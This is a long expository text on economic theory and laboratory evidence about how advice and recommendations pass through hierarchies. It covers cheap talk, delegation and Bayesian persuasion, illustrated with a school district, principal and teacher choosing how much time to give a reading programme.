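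It matters whether the director or the principal is more biased, because the director is the one who knows the right share. If her bias is 0.1 and the principal's is 0.02, only two grades remain and the teacher's loss is 0.031, three times as high as when the principal is the more biased of the two. The director can shade her report whenever the right share is close to a cut-off, whereas the principal knows only the grade and so has to exaggerate by a whole grade or not at all.

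A middle layer also cannot improve the information. If the principal always translates a given grade in the same way, the director knows what the teacher will choose in response to each message. She is in effect picking from a fixed list of the teacher's choices, just as she would if she wrote to the teacher herself, so her temptation at each cut-off is the same.

Sending a message through two go-betweens separately can preserve a grade that would be lost if it passed through them in turn. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives an example in which the sender has a bias of 0.1 and the two go-betweens each have a bias of 0.8. In a chain, each go-between would always exaggerate. If the sender instead tells both of them separately and both report to the decision maker, two grades get through. The decision maker treats any disagreement as a sign that the right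 answer is zero, which both go-betweens would hate, so neither exaggerates alone. The arrangement is fragile because one honest mistake by either of them would cut the programme to nothing.

### When the principal sometimes changes the message

These conclusions depend on the principal always treating the same message in the same way. Suppose the director is very keen on the programme, with a bias of 0.3. Nothing she tells the teacher directly is credible, so the teacher spends half the hour on the programme whatever the memo recommends. Now add a sceptical principal with a bias of −0.1, who wants slightly less than the right share.

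Formulas in the supplementary appendix give this equilibrium. The director writes "a little" when the right share is below 0.2 and "a lot" otherwise. The principal always passes on "a little", but tones "a lot" down to "a little" three times in eight. A teacher who hears "a lot" expects a right share of 0.6 and chooses that. When she hears "a little", she knows the principal may have toned the message down, so she chooses 0.4.

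Nobody gains by acting differently. A principal who reads "a lot" expects the right share to be 0.6 and wants 0.5, which is as far from 0.4 as from 0.6, so he is indifferent about which message to pass on. A director who knows that the right share is 0.2 also wants 0.5 and is also indifferent. The teacher's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.073.

The principal makes the director's messages more informative by not passing them on faithfully. If he passed them on unchanged, "a little" would lead the teacher to spend 0.1 of the hour, and a director this keen would never write it. She is willing to write it because his editing raises the teacher's response to 0.4. An unbiased principal would not help, because he would pass everything on accurately and the director would be no more believable than before.

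The order of the people in the middle now matters too. A literacy coach with a bias of 0.2 passes both grades on faithfully if she stands between the director and the principal. If she stands between the principal and the teacher, the principal has already toned down some of the messages that reach her as "a little". When she reads "a little", she therefore expects the right share to be 0.4, and her bias makes her want 0.6. She writes "a lot" whichever message she receives, so the teacher learns nothing.

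The appendix offers a more natural reading of the principal's random choice, in which the director and the teacher are slightly unsure how sceptical he is. A principal who is a little more sceptical than they expect always tones the message down, and one who is a little less sceptical never does, so the choice looks random to the teacher. In a district with thirty schools, about three-eighths of principals would tone down a strong recommendation and the rest would pass it on unchanged.

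The ideal principal for this director would have a bias of about −0.13, which would reduce the teacher's loss to 0.070. Maxim Ivanov showed in 2010 that a go-between with a suitable bias can do as well as the best neutral one. Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The art of brevity*, attribute gains like this to the noise that the go-between introduces. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative committees as information intermediaries*, found that a legislature that depends on a lobbyist for information can do best by appointing a biased committee to deal with the lobbyist.

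### How much noise can help

A neutral mediator has no stake in the decision. The director reports to him in private, and he recommends a share to the teacher by a publicly known rule that may involve chance. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, draw on an earlier result that the teacher's loss under the best such rule is b(1 − b)/3 for biases up to one half. For a bias of 0.02, the loss is 0.0065, the same as with five grades and no mediator. Direct talk does as well as the best mediator whenever the bias equals 1/(2N²) for some whole number N. The bias in the main example, 0.02, is 1/(2 × 5²), so no mediator could improve on direct talk there.

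At other levels of bias, a few errors can help. The game theorist Roger Myerson gave an early example in which one person can communicate with another by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, but cannot do so through a reliable messenger. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) applied the idea to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that a small enough amount of noise improves the outcome at almost every level of bias below one half.

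In their example, the sender's bias is 0.1 and one message in 126 is replaced by a random one. The sender uses one particular message for values between 0.04 and 0.32, another for values above 0.32, and any of the countless remaining messages for values below 0.04. An error therefore nearly always looks like a message for the lowest grade. A receiver who gets one of these messages knows it has a one in six chance of being an error, so he chooses 0.10 instead of 0.02. This makes the lowest grade acceptable to a sender who wants a slightly higher choice.

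Without errors, this sender could use only two grades, and the receiver's loss would be 0.0308. With errors, the loss is 0.0300, the lowest any mediator could achieve. The third grade alone would have reduced the loss by 0.0028, but the lost messages and the doubt about the lowest grade add back 0.0019.

The gain here is less than 3 per cent. It is largest at a bias of 0.25, where the best mediator reduces the loss by a quarter, from 0.083 to 0.0625. Noise therefore helps mainly when the sender is too biased to say much directly. The errors it causes must also all look like the lowest grade, which is unlikely if the principal forgets memos or garbles them at random.

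People can create useful randomness by talking in stages. In a model by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, which Blume and colleagues summarise, the sender and receiver first hold a meeting whose success neither of them controls. The sender gives a rough indication at the meeting and sends a detailed report only if it succeeds. Because she dislikes the risk that no details will follow, she reveals more at the start.

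### Deciding who reports to whom

In these examples, only the director had any information. On the way up, many teachers each hold part of the knowledge, and the person in the middle has something to add. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, asked how a manager in this position should arrange the reporting.

Suppose the director wants to match the programme's share of the reading budget to its unknown success rate. Two teachers have each tried the programme with one class and seen it succeed or fail. Both want a larger share than she does, by the same bias b. She can have both report to her, or have the first report to the second and hear only from the second.

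If she believes reports sent directly by two teachers, she chooses a budget share of 1/4 after no successes, 1/2 after one and 3/4 after two. A teacher who reports a failure as a success raises the share by 1/4, so he is honest only if his bias is at most 1/8. If she listens to one teacher and ignores the other, she chooses 1/3 after a failure or 2/3 after a success, and the teacher she listens to is honest if his bias is at most 1/6.

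In the chain, the second teacher combines the two results and tells the director either that both classes failed or that at least one succeeded. She chooses 1/4 in the first case and 5/8 in the second. These choices are further apart than with direct reports, so a lie would push her choice further past the one the teachers want, and they are honest up to a bias of 3/16. The director's expected loss is 0.042 with two honest reports, 0.052 with the chain, 0.056 with one honest report and 0.083 with none. Direct reports are best for biases up to 1/8, and the chain is best from there to 3/16.

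The second teacher here does what March and Simon called absorbing uncertainty. He hides from the director whether one class succeeded or two, and she is better informed as a result, because teachers with this bias would not have given her a more detailed report truthfully. This doesn't contradict the finding that a middle layer with consistent habits cannot improve information, because the middle layer in the chain it describes knew only what the director had told it.

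With more people, Migrow found that the manager should group those with similar biases under a leader who collects their results and passes on a coarse summary. A single group is often best if their biases are close together and far from the manager's. Keeping people apart can also help, because someone who doesn't know what the others have found has fewer opportunities to gain from lying. A school where each grade has a leader who reports to the principal for the team roughly fits this arrangement. The manager has to refuse to hear from group members directly. Migrow considers this easier to keep up than a promise about pay, since people have no reason to send careful reports to someone who ignores them.

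### Letting the person who knows decide

The director could also let the teacher choose. Suppose the teacher knows the right share for her class, the director has the right to decide, and the teacher wants 0.1 less than the director does. If the director asks and then decides, the teacher can convey two grades, and the director's expected loss is 0.031. If the director lets the teacher decide, the class always spends 0.1 less than the director would like, and the director's loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

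*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) builds on this comparison. When values are evenly spread, the director's expected loss is 1/48 + b² with two grades and only b² with delegation. More grades are possible only when the bias is smaller, and even then her loss is larger than with delegation. The director is therefore better off delegating whenever the teacher could tell her anything credible. Even when the teacher can't, delegating is better than deciding without the teacher's advice until the bias reaches about 0.29. The best possible mediator would beat delegation once the bias exceeds 0.25.

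By the same arithmetic, a teacher does better to obey when the director is the one who knows. If the director's bias were 0.02, a teacher who could be sure of getting the director's exact figure, and who followed it, would lose only 0.0004, compared with 0.0065 when she interprets the director's grades herself. Who should decide depends on who knows more about what matters for the class.

Dessein also found that a middle layer can reduce the director's loss. Suppose the teacher's bias is 0.3. The director's loss is 0.090 if the teacher decides and 0.083 if the director decides without her. If the director instead hands the decision to a principal with half the teacher's bias, the teacher can tell him something credible, because their biases differ by only 0.15. The director's loss then falls to 0.066. An earlier version of the paper, Dessein (2000), describes such intermediaries as a way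 to limit the loss of control while preserving enough communication.

Dessein found that keeping a veto over the teacher's choice usually makes the director worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A fixed minimum is better. If the director with the 0.1 conflict lets the teacher choose any share of at least 0.1, her loss falls from 0.010 to 0.0087. But, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, she may break a promise to accept any share the minimum allows, because a teacher who chooses 0.4 reveals that the right share is 0.5.

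Delegation looks less attractive if the teacher has to gather information first. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision finds out which option he would like best. One who has to convince someone else may learn things that are equally useful to both of them, and in those cases communication works better than delegation. A teacher with a free choice might find out which programme takes the least preparation, while one who had to persuade her principal might look at reading scores.

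### Unknown biases and repeated memos

Everyone in these models knows everyone else's bias exactly, which is rarely true of a teacher and a director who have never met. Some doubt about the director's bias can help the teacher. Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied a receiver who isn't sure whether the sender is biased, and in some of their equilibria an unbiased sender can reveal low values exactly. A director who might be impartial can recommend a precise small amount, while one known to love new programmes could only recommend "a little".

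Jain and Roy consider a bias whose size depends on something neither party knows yet, such as next year's demand for a product. Suppose the district has an even chance of winning a grant for using the programme, and the director's bias will be 0.28 if it wins and 0.02 if it doesn't. If everybody learns the result before she writes the memo, the teacher's loss is 0.083 with the grant and 0.0065 without it, an average of 0.045. If nobody knows the result by then, her expected bias is 0.15 and the teacher's loss is 0.043. News about the grant therefore makes the memo slightly less useful on average, although the news has nothing to do with reading.

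The assumption that there is only one decision probably matters more. A sender can earn credibility through a good record or long acquaintance, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Even in one-off laboratory games, senders tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Another family of models assumes that the sender can commit to a reporting rule in advance, in which case a director would do best to promise exact figures.

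Reputation can replace such a promise. Suppose teachers believe the director's exact figures until they catch her exaggerating, and after that believe only the coarse grades. With a bias of 0.1, exaggerating once gains her 0.010 this year but loses her 0.031 in every later year. She will be honest if she cares about next year even a third as much as about this one. With a bias of 0.02, about a sixteenth as much is enough.

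However, the teachers have to be able to catch her. A teacher can learn very little about whether the right share was 0.4 or 0.5 from a class of twenty-five whose scores barely move. She could learn more from the pooled scores of all thirty schools, but the director compiles them and may have changed jobs by the time they arrive.

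## Theory: evidence that each layer can filter but not add to

A director who wants only a few more minutes of a programme than the teacher does would do best to promise to report exact figures, but one who wants the programme in every classroom, whether or not it works, would rather promise something vaguer. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how vague the sender's report should be to serve her aims. In their model, the sender chooses a reporting rule before she knows the facts, and the receiver sees the rule. The sender must then report whatever the rule produces, good or bad.

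### Choosing the test in advance

Suppose a new reading programme either works in a school or doesn't, and everybody puts the chance that it works at 30 per cent. A teacher who adopts it gains 1 if it works and loses 1 if it doesn't, so she adopts it if she thinks the chance that it works is at least 50 per cent. The district wants her to adopt it whether or not it works.

If the district tells the teacher nothing, she never adopts. If it runs a perfect trial and publishes the result, she adopts 30 programmes in every 100. The district can get more programmes adopted by using a lenient pass mark. Suppose all 30 programmes that work pass the trial, along with 30 of the 70 that don't. The district then recommends 60 programmes, half of which work. When the teacher hears a recommendation, she puts the chance that the programme works at exactly 50 per cent and adopts it.

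She knows the pass mark and why the district chose it, so she hasn't been fooled, and adopting is still no worse for her than refusing. The district can't get her to adopt more than 60 programmes, because at least half of those it recommends have to work and only 30 do. Someone harder to convince, who requires a 70 per cent chance that a programme works, will accept at most 30/0.7 recommendations, or about 43.

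In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, which uses the same numbers, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the outcome to a judge. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty but convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

The lenient trial leaves the teacher no better off than no trial would, because her 30 gains and 30 losses cancel. She learns for certain that the programmes the district doesn't recommend don't work, but she wouldn't have adopted those anyway. If the chance of success had been 60 per cent from the start, the district would have done best to run no trial, since she would have adopted every programme.

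### A cautious principal in the middle

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) and *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) independently extended the model to a chain of people. Only the first person sees the facts. Each later person sees the rules the earlier ones chose, then chooses a rule for passing on whatever arrives. Later people can merge or blur messages, which economists call garbling, but they cannot add information.

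Suppose a principal sits between the district and the teacher. He gains 3 when she adopts a programme that works and loses 7 when she adopts one that doesn't, so he wants her to adopt a programme only if its chance of working is at least 70 per cent. If the district kept its lenient trial, only 30 of the 60 programmes adopted would work, bringing him gains of 90 and losses of 210. He would do better to withhold the results from the teacher, who would then adopt nothing.

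The district can foresee this, so it raises the pass mark until 70 per cent of the programmes that pass are ones that work. It now recommends 43 programmes in 100, of which 30 work and 13 don't, and the principal is just willing to pass these recommendations on. Although the principal can only remove information, the teacher is better informed because of him, and she comes out 17 ahead, out of a possible 30.

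In this equilibrium the principal passes on exactly what he receives. Mahzoon proved that the outcome can always be described this way, with only the first person in the chain concealing anything. Suppose that in some equilibrium the principal blurs the district's results. The district could instead blur them in the same way before sending them. The principal would then have fewer options, but they would still include the one he had chosen, so he would pass the message on unchanged.

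Researchers who study real chains by comparing documents can miss a layer's influence. The principal is the reason the district recommends 43 programmes and not 60, but a researcher who compared the district's memo with the principal's note would find no difference between them and might conclude that he had no influence.

Arieli and colleagues showed that a single go-between never helps the sender. The district could blur its own results to produce anything that reaches the teacher through the principal, so the principal can only rule out some of the district's options.

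### The same people in a different order

If the district and the principal swap aims, the district wants adoption only at 70 per cent or more, perhaps because it pays for failures, and the principal wants every programme adopted.

If the district ran a perfect trial and the principal passed on the results, the teacher would adopt the 30 programmes that work, and all three would be better off than with no adoption. But the principal chooses his rule after seeing the district's. His best rule is to report all the successes and three in seven of the failures as successes. The teacher then adopts 60 programmes, half of which work, and the district gains 90 but loses 210.

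The district cannot protect itself by choosing a different trial. Only 30 per cent of programmes work, so any trial that sometimes convinces the teacher must also produce weaker results. The principal can mix these with the convincing results until the teacher is exactly undecided, and the district then loses 2 on average from each adoption. It therefore runs no trial, and the teacher adopts nothing.

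The principal has made himself worse off, since he would have preferred 30 adoptions to none. He could avoid this if he committed to passing results on unaltered before the district decided whether to run a trial. The model doesn't allow that, because each person chooses a rule only after seeing the earlier ones. In practice, a principal with a long and visible record of honest reporting might come close to making such a commitment, so the prediction of complete breakdown is probably too gloomy for people who have worked together for years.

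The order matters even if the district stays the same. Suppose the cautious principal and an area superintendent who wants everything adopted both sit between the teacher and the district that always wants adoption. If the superintendent comes first, 43 recommendations get through. If the principal comes first, he passes on nothing, because he knows that the superintendent will water down whatever he passes on.

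In the cheap-talk equilibria where nobody randomises, the order of the go-betweens makes no difference, because each of them takes the teacher's reading of every message as given. With commitment, a person's rule changes what a recommendation means to the teacher, so each person has to reckon with the rules that come after. (With cheap talk, these particular people would get nothing across in either order, because a district that always wants adoption would recommend every programme.)

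### Who settles what gets through

Mahzoon found that when there are two possible facts and two possible actions, very few people determine the outcome, however long the chain is. Somebody who never wants adoption will pass on nothing. But if everybody in the chain wants the programmes that work adopted and the others left alone, the teacher learns the whole truth, even if people's thresholds for adoption are far apart. A supervisor who wants adoption at a 10 per cent chance of success gains 9 from a success and loses 1 from a failure. He is much keener to adopt than the teacher, but he too does best when she adopts the 30 programmes that work and no others.

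If anyone in the chain wants a programme adopted whether or not it works, the outcome depends on the most demanding person in the chain, including the teacher. If that person is closer to the teacher than everyone who always wants adoption, their threshold sets the number of recommendations. Otherwise nothing gets through. Adding ten supervisors with lower thresholds would change nothing, provided they don't want failing programmes adopted.

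A separate paper with the same main title, *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, presented at the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes two natural strategies for a sender in such a chain. She can try to persuade the person immediately above her, or whoever in the chain is hardest to persuade. In the example, the district follows the second strategy, because it sets its pass mark for the principal.

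Most programmes work to varying degrees, which makes the chain more fragile. Suppose a programme's benefit is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the teacher adopts it if she expects a benefit of at least 0.6. The district sorts programmes into those above and below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4, the average benefit is 0.7 in the upper group and 0.2 in the lower group. The two averages differ by 0.5 whatever the cut-off. A principal who requires an expected benefit of at least 0.7 will pass this sorting on.

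Suppose a superintendent now sits between the principal and the teacher, and he wants any programme with a benefit of 0.1 or more adopted. He wants even the lower group adopted, so he adds some of it to the recommendations until the teacher expects a benefit of only 0.6. The principal foresees this and passes on nothing. A superintendent who required 0.25 would not have changed the recommendations. In Mahzoon's result for evenly spread benefits, no information gets through when a lenient person stands between a demanding one and the receiver and the lenient person's threshold is more than half a point below the demanding person's. Lenient people did no harm when programmes either worked or failed, but real school programmes look more like the graded case.

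### Adding somebody at the end

Adding a literacy coach between the principal and the teacher can still improve the outcome when the district is cautious and the principal is eager. The coach wants adoption only if the chance of success is at least 90 per cent. The principal would still like to mix in failures until the teacher was undecided, but the coach would then pass on nothing. So the principal includes only as many failures as the coach will accept, and the teacher hears 33 recommendations, of which 30 work.

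The district now gains 90 and loses about 23, so it is willing to run the perfect trial. The principal gets 33 adoptions instead of none. Both are better off because of a second go-between who can only remove information.

Arieli and colleagues found this effect in a more general setting and called it surprising, since one go-between can never help the sender. In one of their examples, the sender wants the receiver to know the truth, but a single go-between would blur the message. When there is a second go-between, she would dislike the blurred version enough to blur it further, leaving the first one worse off. He therefore passes the message on unchanged.

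The sender may also need more kinds of message when there is more than one go-between. With one go-between, she never needs more messages than there are possible facts. In another example, with two possible facts and two go-betweens, she needs three. The receiver starts out thinking there is a 25 per cent chance that the answer is yes, and the sender wants to leave him at even odds as often as possible. She sends "no" two-thirds of the time, "even odds" a sixth of the time and "certainly yes" a sixth of the time. She gains nothing from "certainly yes", but the go-between next to her values it and would blur all her messages if she sent it any less often.

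Mahzoon concluded from this that chief executives and presidents should choose a vice president more demanding than anyone else in the chain. The more demanding the last person is, the more the decision maker learns. The teacher comes out 27 ahead with a coach who requires 90 per cent, and almost 30 ahead with one who requires 99. In the simple case, adding a second such person brings no further gain.

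But the advice is risky to follow. A coach who can never be satisfied passes on nothing, so the best choice is very close to the worst one, and the teacher would need to know the coach's threshold almost exactly. She also rarely gets to choose, because districts appoint principals and newly elected mayors sometimes replace them. A district that wanted every programme adopted would pick a principal who agreed with it, and the teacher would be back to 60 recommendations, half of which work.

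Setting up a second route to the teacher may be easier than putting the right person at the end of the first. Arieli and colleagues cite work by Laclau and others on networks in which information can travel in both directions. In these networks, a sender with two separate routes to the receiver can do as well as if they spoke directly, because she can check whether somebody altered a message on one route and resend it along the other.

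### When the district can tamper with the report

Officials rarely commit to a rule for what they will disclose, although the model assumes they do. A director usually writes her memo after she has seen the results. If nothing binds her, the model becomes one of cheap talk, and a director who always wants adoption can't say anything credible.

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit the assumption is strong but list settings where it is a reasonable approximation. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Schools choose coarse grading policies before grading anyone, and firms fix in advance what a performance review will collect. Leading medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that their results still hold if the sender can hide evidence but not fake it, provided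 the receiver knows which test the sender ran.

A district could meet these conditions by publishing the design of its trial and letting a university run it. It is harder to imagine the principal meeting them, because he would have to announce which results he planned to leave out.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, studied partial commitment. The sender announces a rule, but the report follows it only with some probability, which they call credibility. The rest of the time, the sender secretly writes the report herself. The receiver can't tell which has happened.

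In the reading example, a district that writes its own report always recommends the programme. With a credibility of 80 per cent, this produces 14 bad recommendations from the 70 programmes that don't work. The teacher will accept up to 30 bad ones, so the district has to make its official trial stricter and let only two in seven of the failures pass. She then hears 60 recommendations, half of them for programmes that work, as she would with full commitment.

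At a credibility of 57 per cent (4/7), the tampering alone produces all 30 bad recommendations, so the official trial has to be perfect. Below that, even a perfect trial can't convince the teacher, and adoptions fall from 60 to none. Lipnowski and colleagues show that sudden collapses like this are common but rarely happen close to full credibility, so a district that tampers with one report in a hundred loses little or nothing.

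A more demanding principal needs a more credible district. The figures below are for 100 programmes and assume that the principal follows his own rule.

| Chance of success the principal requires | Programmes recommended | Teacher's net gain | Credibility the district needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 60 | 0 | 57% |
| 65% | 46 | 14 | 77% |
| 70% | 43 | 17 | 82% |
| 90% | 33 | 27 | 95% |

This changes the advice about whom to put last. If the district's credibility is 80 per cent, a principal who requires 65 per cent lets 46 recommendations through, and one who requires 70 per cent lets none through. The teacher should want the most demanding principal the district can satisfy. Even a principal who asks for too much leaves her no worse off than having no principal, because she gains nothing on net when the district reports to her directly.

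Less credibility can even help the receiver. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75 per cent, 0 if it thinks the chance is below 25 per cent, and 1 otherwise. If the bank is fully credible, the head of state chooses a report that is right three times in four. The firm then invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, an average of 1.5. Its expected profit is 0.25, the same as without a report.

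If the bank's credibility is only two-thirds, that report no longer persuades the firm to invest 2. The head of state has to commission a completely accurate report, so that good news is still informative even though she might have written it herself. Average investment falls to 1.33 and the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. Below two-thirds, the firm ignores the report and invests 1. Mistrust can benefit the receiver only if a fully credible sender would have kept some useful bad news vague. The district in the reading example hides nothing about the programmes it rejects, so its tampering does not help the teacher.

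Someone other than the sender could commit to a rule. *Mediated Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) considers a sender who already knows the facts and can prove them, and a neutral mediator who has announced a rule. In the reading example, the district would send its full results to a review body. The body would recommend every programme with proof of success, three in seven of those with proof of failure, and none for which the district sent nothing. A district with a failed programme would then send the proof, because doing so gives the programme a three-in-seven chance of being recommended and sending nothing gives it no chance. The teacher would hear the same 60 recommendations as if the district itself had made the commitment.

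Whitmeyer and Zhang show that when the sender wants the same thing whatever the facts are, this works in general only if every possible fact has its own proof. In the reading example, proof of success would be enough, because the body could recommend three in seven of the programmes for which the district sent nothing. A district that could prove only failure would get no adoptions, because it could always pass off a failure as a success by sending nothing. The scheme also moves the problem to the review body, which would have to knowingly approve failures. That would be harder to defend in public than a lenient pass mark, which looks like an ordinary decision about a test.

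### Later players with evidence of their own

In all these chains, everyone after the first person can only remove information. Wu's *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (2018) and Li and Norman's *Sequential persuasion* (2021) study the opposite case, in which each person can run a further test and the decision maker sees all the results.

Wu adds a defence lawyer to the prosecutor's example. The equivalent here would be a teachers' union that opposes every new programme and can run its own study after the district's. Suppose the district recommends 43 programmes, of which 30 work. The union could design a study that confirms 17 of the successes beyond doubt and leaves the other 26 programmes with even odds of working. Slightly more doubt would stop the teacher from adopting those 26, so the union could hold the district to 17 adoptions. The district does better to run a perfect trial from the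 start, which gets it 30 adoptions and leaves the union with nothing to add.

The teacher therefore learns everything. If the same union sat in the middle of a chain and could only filter evidence, it would pass on nothing, and she would learn nothing. Opposition helps her only when the opponent can produce evidence, not just withhold it.

Adding people also has a different effect when everyone can add evidence. Li and Norman found that a new person who goes first never reduces what the decision maker learns, but one who joins later may. In the filtering chain, by contrast, the person at the end can rescue the message. They also found that repeated rebuttals add almost nothing. They mention the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which economists for the two sides analysed the same data, reached very different conclusions and answered each other's reports in turn. In Li and Norman's model,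 each expert could have put everything into one report, which real experts may not manage.

Both papers assume that a study of any precision is free. A principal with fifty second-graders can't run a study precise enough to show whether a programme adds 0.10 SD to reading scores, so he can do little more than filter the trial evidence. A union with a research office, or a group of districts that pooled their results, could be in Wu's position.

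## Laboratory experiments on advice, authority and retelling

Every chain in these models includes a person who knows something and a person who has to decide how far to believe her. Economists have studied such pairs in the laboratory since the 1990s. They tell one participant a fact, pay the two participants for different outcomes, and compare what the first participant tells the second with the truth.

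### Senders who reveal too much

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had students in Los Angeles play a numbers game based on Crawford and Sobel's model. A computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number that was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. She sent a message about it to the other player, the receiver, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. He earned 110 points for matching the secret number and fewer the further off he was. She earned most if his choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed amount, her bias, which both players knew. No two players were paired more than once. Average earnings ranged from about $10 to $32 a session, plus a $5 fee.

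In theory, the sender can reveal everything when the bias is 0.5, but when it is 4 her messages will carry no information and the receiver will always choose 5. The table shows each predicted correlation followed by the one Cai and Wang found. A correlation of 1 means two numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other.

| Sender's bias | Secret number and message | Message and choice | Secret number and choice |
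|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, found 0.92 | 1.00, found 0.97 | 1.00, found 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, found 0.90 | 0.87, found 0.92 | 0.87, found 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, found 0.73 | 0.71, found 0.79 | 0.71, found 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, found 0.39 | 0, found 0.54 | 0, found 0.21 |

Less information got through as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than they should have and receivers trusted them more than they should have.

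This extra honesty did the receivers little good. With a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, but would have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The senders gained roughly what the receivers lost. The messages were still useful to anyone who discounted them. When a sender with this bias sent "5", the secret number averaged 3.25. A receiver who believed the message and chose 5 earned about 70 points, and one who chose 3 would have earned about 80. At the middle biases, too, the receivers' choices followed the secret number slightly less closely than theory predicts, although the messages were more informative than predicted.

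Cai and Wang explain this by how many steps ahead people think. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders add their bias to the number, and similar receivers subtract it. In theory these adjustments continue until exact figures mean nothing, but most people seem to stop after a step or two. About three-quarters of the students fitted one of these types. When a truthful sender met a receiver who subtracted, or an exaggerating sender met a receiver who believed, the choice came out wrong. The pattern didn't fade over 31 rounds of practice. It also held when senders had only a rough idea of the secret number, so receivers were probably not just deferring to an expert.

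*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports a similar game with 118 students in Taiwan, who earned about $29 each. They played 20 rounds with five possible numbers and then 40 rounds with three. When both players wanted the same thing, senders misreported in only 8 of 245 cases with five numbers and never with three, so the students understood the game. When their interests differed, senders again revealed more than theory predicts, though the gap was smaller with three numbers. About one sender in eight told the plain truth in both games. The share who exaggerated by exactly their bias fell from 39 per cent with five numbers to 25 per cent with three, while the share who exaggerated by more rose.

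Hsieh and Wang conclude that organisations should design simple channels of communication. This conclusion is odd because a sender who takes the extra step in the three-number game always sends "3", which gives the receiver no information. All participants also played the simpler game second, so practice may explain part of the difference.

Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, compared messages sent as numbers from 1 to 9 with messages in the senders' own words. Senders who could use their own words still revealed more than the model predicts. Teachers also read sentences rather than numbers, so a director can probably tell them more than the model's coarse grades allow. But some teachers will take her too literally, and others will discount an honest memo.

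### A go-between with no aims of its own

The theory also predicts that a biased sender may become more honest if something occasionally scrambles her messages to the receiver. Blume, Lai and Lim (2023), in *Mediated talk*, compared direct messages with messages sent through a scrambling device, which follows a fixed rule and gains nothing from the outcome.

*Mediated Talk*, an earlier version by Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), sets out the game. The sender knows which of two equally likely situations, s or t, is true. The receiver has a safe choice, which earns him 100 points in s and 90 in t. He also has two bold choices, each of which earns him 120 in one situation and nothing in the other. Without information he plays safe and earns 95 on average. In s, the sender wants him to know the truth, because she earns 110 if he makes the matching bold choice and 60 if he plays safe. In t, she earns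 130 if he plays safe, 80 if he wrongly makes the bold choice for s, and 10 if he makes the bold choice for t. If he believed her, she would say "s" every time, so he learns nothing from direct messages.

The device passes on "t" unchanged but turns "s" into "t" half the time. A receiver who gets "s" knows it is true. One who gets "t" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is true, so he plays safe. The sender no longer gains by lying. In t, she earns 130 by saying "t" and would average 105 by saying "s". If both play this way, the receiver's average rises from 95 to 100 and the sender's from 95 to 107.5.

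The students moved in the predicted direction. With direct messages, most senders ended up sending the same message in both situations, while with the device the most common strategy was to send a different message in each. But a substantial fraction of senders still hid the situation when they had the device, and receivers treated the messages as more informative than they were. On average, receivers earned less than they would have by always playing safe, with or without the device.

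Whether the device helped also depended on the words the players used. In the 2019 version, it made no difference whether players exchanged statements about the situation or instructions about what to choose, but all of these fitted the device's rule. The published study also tried a language that did not fit, and the device then did not help. Suppose, for example, that the device scrambled "t" and left "s" alone. The players could do just as well as before if they swapped the meanings of the two words, but somebody would have to start by calling s "t". Blume and colleagues had predicted the failure from a model in which people start from the plain meaning of words. Several more standard methods of choosing between equilibria all led to the same, quite different prediction, which was wrong.

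The device followed a fixed rule that the players knew, which makes it closer to a review body with published procedures. The experiment doesn't test the case of the sceptical principal who tones down three strong memos in eight, because he has to want to do so and the teacher has to guess how often he does.

Blume, Lai and Lim also review related experiments in an encyclopedia entry, *Mediated Talk* (2024). In one, Chassang and Zehnder studied whistleblowing in organisations and found that a mediator who garbles reports by a fixed rule gets more information out of people than direct questions do. This might help a district get teachers to admit they have dropped a programme. In another, *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila had pairs of participants negotiate over a resource, each knowing only their own strength. Participants sent more sincere messages when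 communicating through a mediator, but the pairs reached peaceful agreements no more often.

The persuasion models assume that a sender is committed to the reporting rule she chooses. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested the role of this commitment by varying the chance that she could secretly rewrite her report after choosing the rule. The more firmly the rule bound her, the more information got through, as theory predicts. But some senders behaved as if they were not bound at all. A district that behaved this way would benefit little from publishing its trial design in advance.

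### Holding on to the right to decide

A superior can also delegate the decision to a subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this encourages the subordinate to find out what the options are worth, and it benefits the superior if their interests are close enough. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had participants play a game based on that model. Many kept the right to decide when they would have earned more by giving it up. Participants with authority also put in more effort than was in their own interest, and a large share of those without it put in too little.

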